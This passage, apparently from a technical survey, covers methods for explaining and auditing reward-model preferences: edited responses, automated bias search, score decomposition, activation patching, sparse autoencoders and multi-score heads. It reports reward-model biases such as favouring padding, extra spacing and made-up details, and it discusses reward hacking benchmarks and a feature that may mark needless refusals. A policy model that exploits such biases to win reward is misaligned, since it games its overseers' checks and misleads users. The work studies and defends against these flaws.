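Even a large score change in the expected direction can be misleading if the edit changed several things. One prompt in *RewardExplainer* was a question about why cattle can fly, and the proposed reason for the preference was that the better response answered directly before giving context. The ADD edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the worse response, and its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. However, that response contained a confused sentence about cattle having wings, so the new opening made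 it clearer as well as more direct. The REMOVE edit is better evidence because it moved the better response's answer to the end but kept the facts. The score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

Reasons can also overlap. For a question about how many legs a MacBook has, the two responses scored 3.61 and −3.13, a gap of 6.73. All three proposed reasons passed both tests.

| Reason | ADD | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|
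| Explains what the object is before answering | +1.46 | −2.29 |
| Clarifies the context to avoid misunderstanding | +5.56 | −0.33 |
| Describes the object's physical structure | +5.73 | −0.69 |
| Sum | +12.76 | −3.31 |

The ADD changes sum to almost twice the gap, while the REMOVE changes sum to about half of it. Any of the three additions could tell the reader that a MacBook is a computer without legs, so the three probably supplied much of the same information. When an edit removed one behavior, the others may still have supplied that information. Reporting any of these changes as a reason's share of the gap would be wrong.

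He and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the reasons the explainer proposed for the same responses were nearly identical in meaning. That check compares the descriptions, not the edits, so it can miss overlap between the edits' effects on the score. A tester can look for this overlap by making two edits together. If the score changes much less than the sum of the changes from each edit alone, the reasons overlap.

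When two properties account for the whole difference between the responses, averaging each property's effect with and without the other divides the gap exactly. In the bicycle example, the count adds 0.2 without the location and 0.3 with it, an average of 0.25. The location adds 1.1 with the wrong count and 1.2 with the right one, an average of 1.15. The two averages sum to the full gap of 1.4. The number of combinations doubles with each additional property, so ten properties would require 1,024 versions.

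Small score changes after an edit need to be compared with the changes caused by edits that shouldn't matter. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that vision-language models used to reward robots can judge the same movements differently when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses formatting and style changes to test whether the preferences of text reward models stay consistent.

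A tester can apply the same idea to one response by making perhaps 20 harmless edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and recording how much the score changes. If these edits typically move the score by 0.3 in either direction, the increase of 0.2 from correcting the bicycle count is too small to show that the count affects the score. The increase of 1.1 from adding the location is evidence that the location does.

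### From single preferences to biases

Tested reasons from many pairs can reveal a model's general tendencies. He and colleagues took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept a reason only if it passed both tests and the model disagreed with the human preference. For RM-Mistral-7B, this led to six potential biases:

- padding the answer with repetition
- formal or technical wording
- repeating the user's own context
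- adding neighboring topics
- assertive wording
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a program to search for biases directly. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes properties that might raise the score. To test each property, the program has another model rewrite responses to include it. It then keeps the most promising properties and asks for variations on them. A property counts as a bias if it raises the average score but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it.

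The final test uses rewriters from three companies and requires results from at least two of them to support the bias, which reduces the risk that a finding reflects one rewriter's habits. For a leading text reward model from Skywork, the search found 17 candidate biases, and 10 passed this test for both the reward model and the judge.

One of the candidates was tripling the spaces between words, which a researcher would be unlikely to put on a preset list. The search began with spelling errors, which lowered the score, then moved to repeated words and then to extra spacing. In answers to political questions, triple spaces raised the score by 0.41 on average in the search, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced answers only 3% of the time.

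A more worrying bias appeared on questions about invented events. Adding made-up details to the answers raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the versions with those details only 16% of the time.

The search covered 20 topics and found candidates in seven. It can easily miss a bias, because the first step only proposes properties that some sampled responses already have. Biases can also be specific to a topic. The same reward model strongly favored lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

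Once developers know about a bias, they can use edited responses to train against it. He and colleagues took pairs with a known human preference, left the better response unchanged and had GPT-4o insert the bias into the worse one. A second GPT-4o call checked that the better response was still better and that only the worse one showed the bias. For RM-Mistral-7B, only 775 of about 3,000 edited pairs passed this check and met a length limit.

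They then fine-tuned each reward model on equal numbers of edited and ordinary pairs. For comparison, they trained a control version on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The figures are percentage accuracies on two benchmarks that measure susceptibility to superficial features.

| Benchmark and model | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardHackBench** | | | |
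| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| **JudgeBiasBench** | | | |
| FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The edited pairs helped in every case, but ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The clearest benefit of editing was on JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B gained over 4 points more than their controls. The Skywork model barely improved. Accuracy on a general benchmark changed by less than 2 points for all three.

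*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that training against one bias may shift the problem to another. The Skywork model, for instance, improved from 69.0% to 74.8% on off-topic responses but fell from 79.5% to 77.1% on sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. Developers should therefore rerun the tests for all known biases after fine-tuning.

### When the responses describe a picture

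These studies of contrastive explanations, double rewriting, trained explainers and bias discovery all use text-only reward models. No published study appears to have used edited responses to explain the preferences of a vision-language reward model. The closest work has other aims. Li and colleagues edit captions to train a reward model. Mathew and Harshit (2025), in *Counterfactual Reward Model Training for Bias Mitigation in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, use counterfactual changes to reduce bias in a reward model for fake news with text and images. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) edits images and text together to find which determines a classifier's prediction.

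Zang and colleagues' unfiltered reward model preferred longer responses, and this preference lengthened the answers of the model trained with it from 274 to 361 tokens on average. Padding a few hundred responses and scoring them again might have revealed the preference before the training run.

A scalar head scores an edited response like any other, so the procedure doesn't need to change. The editing is harder, though, because the tester has to control whether each edited response is true of the picture. A rewriter asked to make the response "Five" more detailed without access to the photograph may invent a woman selling flowers. The edit then adds a false claim as well as detail, and the tester can't tell which changed the score. The rewriter should therefore be given the picture. It may still miscount the bicycles, so a person should check at least a sample of the edits.

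The instructions also need adjusting. A ban on correcting mistakes or adding facts makes sense for testing style, but it would rule out correcting a bicycle count, and a tester would want to check that kind of reason here.

Finally, a reason may concern the match between the response and the picture, which no edit to the text can change without also changing the words. Replacing "Five" with "Three" makes the count correct, but it also introduces a different word, which the reward model might favor with any picture. The tester can add control edits to the losing response:

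| Edited response | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "Three" | A correct count |
| "Four" | A different word that is still wrong |
| "Five, all leaning against the railing" | A true detail |
| "Five, all standing beside a fountain" | A false detail of similar length |

If "Three" and "Four" raise the score equally, the correct count isn't the reason. If the true and false details raise it equally, the model is rewarding detail whether or not it is true, like the text model that favored made-up details. If "Three" scores well above "Four", the score may depend on the number of bicycles in the picture or only on the word "three". Scoring the same two responses with a picture of four bicycles, as in the crossed test, can distinguish these explanations because the words stay the same.

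## Breaking the score down inside the model

Editing a response shows what changes its score, but not how the network computes it. A user who has the weights can record what each layer adds to the last token's hidden state and calculate how much that adds to the score. With a linear head, this takes only multiplication and addition, and the parts sum exactly to the score, but interpreting the parts is harder.

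### The score as a sum

Each layer of the language model has two components. An attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP component (a small feed-forward network) processes each token on its own. Neither replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, so the last token's final hidden state is its initial embedding e plus everything the components added:

h = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

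The score is w·h + b, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products:

r = w·e + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ + b

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, so this decomposition gives 57 terms and a constant. No term represents the image alone, because visual information reaches the last token only through the attention components.

Suppose a toy model has one attention component, one MLP component and a hidden state of two numbers. The reward direction is (1, 2) and the constant is 0.1. Both responses end with the same special token, so the hidden state at that token starts from the same embedding.

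| Part | Output, "Three, all leaning against the railing" | Share of score | Output, "Five" | Share of score | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attention | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.6 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| MLP | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.0 | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Constant | – | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | – | 2.1 | – | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The embedding accounts for more than half of the losing response's score but none of the gap between the two responses' scores. Someone explaining a preference should therefore break down the gap rather than each score separately.

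Llama and Qwen models divide the final hidden state by its root mean square, s, before the head uses it. The sum remains exact if we divide every part by the same s. But s depends on all the parts and differs between responses, so a component can contribute to the score gap between two responses even if its output is the same for both.

### What reward-lens measured

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for this kind of analysis and argues that reward models are in some ways easier to analyze than models that write text. A reward model outputs one number instead of a probability for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens, and its head already provides the direction to measure along. Preference data also comes in pairs, which provide the contrast that many interpretability methods need.

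Nadaf tested the library on two 32-layer text reward models. Skywork-Reward has a single linear head, while ArmoRM combines 19 named scores. Each model scored about 695 pairs from a text benchmark, covering helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

One of the library's tools applies the reward direction to the hidden state after every layer, as if the model ended there. In Skywork-Reward, the gap first reached half its final value at 90% to 93% of the model's depth on average. In ArmoRM it did so at 64% to 78%, with much more variation between pairs.

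The lower layers may still contain information about which response is better. Training fits the reward direction only to the final hidden state, so if a middle layer encodes the same judgment along another direction, this tool will miss it.

The breakdown by component gave similar results. In Skywork-Reward, the last MLP component was among the ten largest contributors in 199 of 200 helpfulness pairs, and the two MLP components before it were among them in 196 and 186. The results for safety and correctness were almost the same. When Nadaf compared the lists of top contributors for different qualities, 82% to 100% of the components on either list were on both. A user therefore learns nothing specific to safety from finding that the last three MLP components contributed most to a safety preference.

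Nadaf also looked for directions that correspond to named concepts, such as confidence, by contrasting the hidden states of responses that differ in them. All six directions tested in Skywork-Reward pointed partly the same way as the reward direction, with cosines of 0.25 to 0.34. The six included both confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites, so the directions probably also capture something the contrasting examples had in common.

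Adding more of a concept's direction to the hidden state raised the score linearly, and the slope divided by the cosine was between 2.8 and 2.95 for all six concepts. A linear head would produce this pattern for any direction added near the end of the network, so the test mostly repeats the cosine measurement. It doesn't show that the model uses the concept when it scores ordinary responses.

### Why a large share can have a small effect

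A component's share includes only what it adds directly. Its output also affects every later component, but the sum counts those effects in the later components' shares. Activation patching measures the direct and indirect effects together. The tester runs the model on one response, replaces one component's output with the output it produced for the other response, and then runs the rest of the network.

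In the toy model, suppose the tester copies the attention output for "Five" into the run on the better response. The MLP component then receives the same input as it did for "Five" and produces the same output, so the score falls from 2.1 to 0.7. Patching attention removes the whole gap of 1.4, even though attention accounts for only 0.2 of it in the sum. Patching the MLP component changes the score by 1.2, the same as its share, because nothing comes after it.

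Nadaf patched all 64 components and compared the size of each component's effect with the size of its share. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite.

| Quality | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

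A component's share did not predict its effect in either model. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, as Nadaf acknowledges, so other pairs could give quite different figures. The two measures can disagree badly, but this comparison doesn't show how often.

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. Later components can compensate for a missing output, while the whole network depends on the early layers. This is plausible for most components, but it can't explain the result for the last one, because only the rescaling and the head come after it and neither can compensate for its output. On the helpfulness pair, the last MLP component had the largest share in Skywork-Reward, 5.60, yet the late MLP components that dominated the sum had almost no effect when patched.

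One possible reason is that the component adds about the same amount to both responses, as the embedding does in the toy model. Another is that the responses differ in length. The swap covers the whole sequence, so if the tokens don't line up, the last token may not receive the component's output from the other response's last token.

The large effects need similar caution. Patching the first MLP component changed the score by 30.31, while the average score gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair was 6.4. Replacing one response entirely with the other would change the score by exactly that pair's gap, so an effect several times larger suggests that the patch created a mixture of two texts unlike anything the model normally processes. The library can flag patched states that are far from ordinary ones, and this check is worth running before using patching results as evidence.

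Patching is also slow. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, the sum takes about 10 seconds per pair, while patching every component takes about 30 minutes. For 300 disputed rankings, the totals are about 50 minutes and 150 hours. Patching only the components with the largest shares would be faster, but on the helpfulness pair it would have missed the early layers, which had the largest effects. Patching several neighboring layers at once is a safer way to save time.

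### What the head's design allows

The exact sum requires a linear head, which may be less accurate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested seven heads on the same backbone. The figures are percent accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

| Head | Exact sum | Reasoning | Hallucination | General | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Yes | 64.5 | 67.4 | 79.1 | 70.3 |
| Two layers, no activation function | Yes | 66.3 | 68.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 |
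| Two layers, tanh | No | 64.5 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 73.7 |
| Two layers, SiLU | No | 67.9 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 75.6 |
| Three layers, SiLU | No | 67.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 70.8 |
| Four layers, SiLU | No | 65.4 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |
| Five layers, SiLU | No | 66.7 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 72.7 |

Two layers without an activation function between them act as one linear layer, so the exact sum still holds. An activation function such as SiLU or tanh makes each unit's response nonlinear, and the exact sum no longer holds. For example, SiLU turns an input of 1 into 0.73 and an input of 2 into 1.76. If two components each add 1 to a unit's input, their separate effects add up to 1.46, and the remaining 0.30 arises only when both are present.

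The best head beats the plain linear one by 5.3 points, mostly because of hallucination detection, where it leads by 12.3 points. A developer who chooses a linear head for easier explanations may therefore lose accuracy on the claims that need checking against the picture. The size of that loss is uncertain. Accuracy on hallucinations drops from 79.7 to 67.2 with a third layer and rises to 73.2 with a fifth, which suggests that chance or training difficulties affect these results considerably.

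When the head is nonlinear, the analyst can still divide the score gap between two responses among the model's components. To do this, the analyst averages the gradient of the score along the straight line between the two responses' final hidden states and uses that average in place of w. The components' shares then add up to the gap, but this is only one of several reasonable ways to divide the part that comes from interactions between components.

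### Shares for individual words

A user may prefer to see which words raised the score. Some heads average the hidden states of several tokens instead of using only the last one. For T tokens,

r = w·(h₁ + … + h_T)/T + b = (w·h₁ + … + w·h_T)/T + b

so the score is exactly a sum of token shares. Suppose the head averages over the response, the constant is 0.2, and each response has two tokens.

| Response | w·h, first word | w·h, "bicycles" | Score |
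|---|---|---|---|
| "Three bicycles" | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| "Five bicycles" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The word "bicycles" accounts for 1.3 of the 1.4 difference, although it appears in both responses. Its hidden state also contains information about the picture, the question and the number before it. In this example, the model detects the wrong count only at the noun. A display that colored each word by its share would highlight "bicycles" and leave "Five" almost unmarked.

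A word's share also differs from the effect of deleting it, because deletion changes T and the hidden states of all later tokens. To find out whether a word matters, the tester still has to edit it and score the response again.

IXC-2.5-Reward averages over all tokens, including those of the prompt. When the picture and question come first, the prompt tokens have the same hidden states for both responses, but their contributions don't quite cancel when the scores are subtracted, because the total number of tokens, T, differs. Suppose the prompt has 300 tokens with an average w·h of 2. They contribute 600/310 = 1.94 to the score of a 10-token response and 600/350 = 1.71 to that of a 50-token one. The prompt tokens alone therefore put the longer response 0.22 points behind.

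Averaging doesn't suit every model. Zhou and colleagues got 66.1% accuracy on matching images to captions when they used the last token, but only 54.6% when they averaged over all tokens.

With a last-token head, one substitute is to apply the head after every token and record how much the score changes. The starting value and these changes also add up to the final score. But training constrains only the final score, so a drop in the middle of a sentence may mean nothing. *ASTERISM* (2026) mentions another approach, dividing the score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. An attention weight shows how much a token's information counts in one component, not whether that information raises or lowers the score.

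### Sparse autoencoders

Components and tokens are parts of the computation, whereas a user usually wants to know about qualities such as politeness or accuracy. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to rewrite a hidden state in such terms. It has many more features than the hidden state has numbers, but only a few are active at once. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, which is zero for most inputs. With a constant vector a and an error ε,

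h = f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M + a + ε

Taking the dot product with the reward direction gives

r = f₁(w·d₁) + … + f_M(w·d_M) + w·a + b + w·ε

A feature's contribution to the score is its activation times w·dᵢ, and the analyst needs to calculate w·dᵢ only once for each feature. If a feature for stating a location has an activation of 2 and its w·dᵢ is 0.5, it adds 1 to the score. This works only for an autoencoder trained on the hidden state that the head uses, because features from a lower layer still pass through the rest of the network.

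The error term can matter even when the autoencoder seems accurate, because training minimizes the error over the whole hidden state and the reward direction w is only one of thousands. Suppose the hidden state has a total variance of 100, of which 0.5 lies along w. An autoencoder that reproduces 99% of the variance leaves 1 unit unexplained, which could include the entire 0.5 that distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Calculating w·ε for each response shows whether this has happened. Nadaf proposes this breakdown for reward models but has not yet run it.

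### Building the features into the model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the error term by making the features the head's only input. They build their model, SARM, in two stages:

1. They train an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text.
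2. They discard all layers above the middle, freeze the autoencoder's encoder, and train the remaining layers and a linear head on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The score is then exactly the sum of each active feature's activation times its weight in the head. With the 8-billion-parameter backbone, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active at once. That can still be a long sum, so a reviewer would normally see only the largest terms.

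On RewardBench 2, a text benchmark, the largest SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model with a full 8-billion-parameter backbone and 72.3 for GPT-4.1 as a judge. This SARM has only 4.3 billion parameters because it discards half the layers. It scored higher than the Skywork model on handling ties between equally good answers (79.6 vs. 71.7) but lower on safety (91.3 vs. 94.2).

Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features help. The paper doesn't report results for a plain linear head on the same middle layer, which would show whether using the features lowers accuracy.

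In tests with a smaller 28-layer backbone, SARM scored 53.6 with features from layer 10, 62.5 from layer 14, 64.2 from layer 21 and 62.9 from layer 28. Once training has adapted the lower layers, SARM can therefore judge responses nearly as well with features from halfway through the network, a much shallower point than the 90% depth in Skywork-Reward.

The design also lets developers change the model's preferences without retraining. Multiplying one feature's weight by k changes a response's score by (k − 1) times that feature's contribution, which has no effect if the feature is inactive. Zhang, Shi and colleagues changed the weight of the feature most associated with safety. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed for other responses. They don't report how the edit affected accuracy, so a developer should rerun the benchmark after any such edit.

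### Do the features explain the preference?

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used an autoencoder to study finished reward models trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. For each of 16,384 features, they added up its activations over all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating.

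They used these features to find the training pairs that most clearly contrast safe and unsafe responses. To test the selection, they reversed the labels of 5% of the pairs and trained a new 1-billion-parameter model. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| How they selected the 5% | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
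| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features clearly identify pairs that mainly teach safety. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest feature scores also raised safety accuracy, from 92.3% to 94.2%. The features are useful for cleaning data, but they don't explain individual rewards. The formula for s doesn't include the reward direction, so a feature can distinguish chosen from rejected responses without affecting the reward.

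In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues tested the effect directly by multiplying the activation of one safety feature by five. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The feature can therefore influence the score selectively, though an activation five times its normal size may never occur in practice. Setting the activation to zero would better show how much the model relies on the feature.

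High accuracy isn't evidence that the features are the reasons for the score either. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) selected the 256 feature directions whose activity differed most between good and bad responses. They measured the hidden state along each direction and trained a small nonlinear head on these measurements, keeping the backbone frozen. The table gives the head's accuracy with different inputs.

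| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected feature directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Random directions are only 1.4 to 2.9 points worse than the selected ones. A few hundred measurements of a hidden state retain much of its information, whether or not each measurement has a meaning, and the head can recombine them. The head is also nonlinear, so its score is not a sum of feature contributions.

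### Names written by a model

Tens of thousands of features are too many to name by hand, so researchers show GPT-4o passages that activate a feature and ask what the passages have in common. The resulting names can be plausible but misleading. SARM has a feature named "ethical considerations" that raises the score, but one of the passages that activate it is a stock closing line inviting further questions. If that passage is typical, the feature partly rewards polite endings.

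*SAFER* names one feature "harmful or unsafe content", but GPT-4o and a human both describe it as responding to text about avoiding harm. The feature is more active in rejected responses, which would fit its name. In one example, however, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a video game, so the feature may indicate needless refusals rather than harmful content.

Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's and human annotators' ratings of how relevant 500 features are to safety. The ratings were identical for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2 points on a 5-point scale. This agreement doesn't establish that a feature's name is accurate or that the feature matters to the score.

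A feature's name is best treated as a proposed reason for the score and tested like any other. If a feature supposedly detects ethical advice, a tester can remove the closing line from a response, keep the advice, and see whether the activation and the score change.

### Tracing a score to parts of the picture

*reward-lens*, SARM, *SAFER* and *SparseRM* all deal with text-only models. No published study appears to apply saliency maps, activation patching or sparse autoencoders to a vision-language reward model with a scalar head. Related work on other models shows what such a study would need.

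A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that most affect a model's output. Some methods estimate the effect from gradients, while others change parts of the input and run the model again. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that gradient-free methods are sometimes more accurate but typically take hundreds of times as long.

For a reward model, the map should show changes in the gap between the two responses' scores. Suppose covering the sky lowers both bicycle responses' scores by 0.5, while covering the bicycles lowers only the correct response's score, by 1.1. A map of the correct response's score would mark both regions, while a map of the gap would mark only the bicycles. The gap map shows where the relevant information is, but it doesn't show whether the model counted correctly.

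Attention weights produce heatmaps with less computation. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) and *Saliency-R1* (2026) use attention-based maps to reward text-writing models for focusing on relevant regions. But attention weights alone don't explain a score. An attention component adds up a vector vⱼ from each earlier token j, multiplied by an attention weight αⱼ, so a visual token's direct share of the score is αⱼ(w·vⱼ), which can be zero even when αⱼ is large.

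This direct share leaves out visual information that reaches the last token through the response's words. Only a few words may carry most of that information. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) measured how much a text-writing model's predictions on geometry problems changed without the image, and found that 3.2% of the reasoning tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total change.

Zhou and colleagues' head may be easier to break down. It uses the last token's hidden state to assign attention weights to the visual tokens, then applies a linear layer to the result. As they describe it, the score is a weighted sum over visual tokens once the attention weights are fixed. Each image region would then have a share of the score, although each visual token also contains some information from the rest of the image.

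Activation patching should be easier with pictures than with the text pairs in *reward-lens*, because the inputs in the crossed test line up. A photograph of a red fence and its blue-fence copy have the same number of visual tokens in the same positions, and the response can stay the same. The tester could copy only the fence's tokens from one run to the other, one layer at a time, and find the layer at which this stops changing the score gap between "red" and "blue". From that layer on, the gap no longer depends on the fence's tokens, so the information must already have reached the text. With Qwen3-VL, the tester would also have to replace the image features that enter at later layers.

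A more basic problem is that sparse autoencoders learn less consistent features for images than for text. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained them on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the backbone of several reward models. On a measure of how consistently each feature responds to a single concept, features at layer 15 scored 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images. For instance, a feature for a park bench might also respond to grass. Training features to cover coherent image regions raised their overlap with those regions from 0.516 to 0.594.

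*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that standard autoencoders tend to learn separate features for images and text, even in models trained to represent both in the same space. *Line of Sight* (2025) recommends balancing the number of image and text tokens in the training data.

Explaining the bicycle preference would require a feature for the match between the bicycles in the picture and the word "three", if the model has one. Separate features for the bicycles and the word would not be enough. Since the comparison happens at the text tokens, an autoencoder would need to learn from the hidden states of both accurate and inaccurate responses to images. The crossed test could then check any candidate feature. For example, a feature for a correct color should be active for the word "red" when the fence is red and inactive for the same word when the fence is blue.

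## Training a head that reports several named scores

A sparse autoencoder learns its features first, and someone has to name them afterwards. A developer who can train a new reward model can instead start by choosing the qualities that matter, then collect labels for each and train the head to output a separate score for each one. These dimension scores add almost no compute, because the backbone still runs once per response and only the head grows. The harder part is making sure that a score named "object counting" responds to counting and not to how good the response seems overall.

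### ArmoRM

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a text-only reward model with 19 named scores. ArmoRM learns directly from ratings that people or language models gave each response on a scale. Developers often turn such ratings into comparisons, which gives a pair rated 5 and 1 the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2. ArmoRM's backbone is an already trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, which stays frozen. A linear layer on the last token's hidden state predicts the 19 ratings, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. Training minimizes the squared error and skips any rating that a dataset lacks.

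Training each score to predict ratings fixes its level, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not do. All ratings run from 0 to 1, so a helpfulness score of 0.8 means the head predicts a helpfulness rating of 0.8, whatever the prompt.

To rank responses, the model still needs a single number. A small network, the gate, reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights that sum to 1. The idea is that safety should count for a lot when the prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when it contains a mathematics problem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss and kept everything else frozen. (Nadaf attributes the uneven way in which preferences form across ArmoRM's layers to this gated design.)

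Most of the 19 scores turned out to correlate strongly with the score for verbosity, so any weighted average of them would have favored long responses. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the correlation became zero on a reference dataset. For example, with λ = 0.4, a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.5 give a corrected score of 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The correction works on average over that dataset, so scores for some kinds of prompt may still have a length bias. The corrected score is also no longer a predicted helpfulness rating.

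ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a text benchmark, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its backbone. Most of the gain was on reasoning and difficult chat prompts, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Some of the gain may come from the additional training data.

### How VL-MDR computes a reward

VL-MDR, which Chen, Huang and colleagues released in April 2026, applies the idea to images. It has 21 dimensions in seven groups, including object counting, object location, geometry and privacy. The backbone is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its image encoder and projector frozen. The head uses the hidden states at the last token of the question and the last token of the response. Since information only flows from earlier tokens to later ones, the first hidden state depends on the picture and the question but not on the response.

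1. One network reads the question's hidden state and estimates how relevant each dimension is. The model keeps the top three.
2. A second network reads the response's hidden state and outputs a number s for each dimension. The logistic function turns it into a score between 0 and 1.
3. A third network reads the question's hidden state and outputs a number u for each dimension. The weight of each of the three selected dimensions is its exp(u) divided by the sum of all three.
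4. The reward is the weighted sum of the three scores.

Suppose the question about the bicycles selects counting, location and single-object attributes, with u = 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Response A, "Three, all leaning against the wall", has the right count but the wrong location. Response B, "Five, all leaning against the railing", has the wrong count but the right location. The scores are invented.

| Dimension | Weight | Score, A | Score, B | Contribution to the gap |
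|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Object location | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.12 |
| Single-object attribute | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reward | – | 0.69 | 0.61 | +0.08 |

The responses differ by 0.4 on both counting and location, in opposite directions, so they would tie if the weights were equal. A wins only because counting has the larger weight. An explanation therefore has to include the weights as well as the scores.

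The gap splits this neatly because both responses share the same weights. (One sentence in the paper describes the weights as depending on the response, but its equations use the question. If the response did affect them, part of the gap would come from the change in weights.)

The names also limit what an explanation can cover. Nearly all 21 dimensions are skills needed to answer a question, such as comparing objects or reading a diagram. None covers the length or tone of the response. The style dimension belongs to the perception group and appears to concern the picture. If VL-MDR learned to prefer longer responses, that preference would have to raise the scores for existing dimensions, such as object location, and a user would read that the longer response had located the objects better.

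Training adds up three losses with equal weight. The first penalizes wrong predictions of which dimensions are relevant. The second compares the two responses on each labeled dimension. With Δ = s_A − s_B, and y = 1 if A won on that dimension or −1 if B did, it is

max(0, 0.3 − yΔ)

and Δ² if the label is a tie. The third loss applies the same formula to the difference between the two total rewards. In the example, if A is the better response overall, the third loss is 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22, so training will try to widen the gap.

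The second and third losses depend only on differences between scores, so a counting score of 0.9 does not have a fixed meaning, as ArmoRM's ratings do. The labelers rated each response from 0 to 10 on every dimension, but the losses use only which response won.

### Labels from three AI judges

Chen, Huang and colleagues collected about 414,000 comparisons from seven public datasets, some labeled by humans and some by AI models. They used three large vision-language models as judges, Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM-4.5V and InternVL3-78B. Each judge named the three dimensions most relevant to the question, and the researchers kept these labels when the judges agreed. Each judge then compared the two responses on those dimensions and gave an overall verdict. The researchers kept a comparison only if all three overall verdicts matched the original preference, which left about 321,000 comparisons, or 77.6%.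 The paper doesn't describe a similar check on which response won each dimension.

The labels are spread very unevenly. Of about 964,000 labels, 16.7% are for object location, 3.7% are for counting, and 0.1% (about 1,000) are for code. VL-MDR's accuracy on the coding pairs of Multimodal RewardBench is 45.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

To find out which parts of the design matter, the researchers trained five versions on the same 200,000 pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench.

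| Version | Overall accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 64.6 | 60.9 |
| 7 broad dimensions | 67.1 | 64.2 |
| 21 dimensions, no labels for who won each | 68.7 | 65.9 |
| 21 dimensions, no selection by question | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| Full design | 70.8 | 70.0 |

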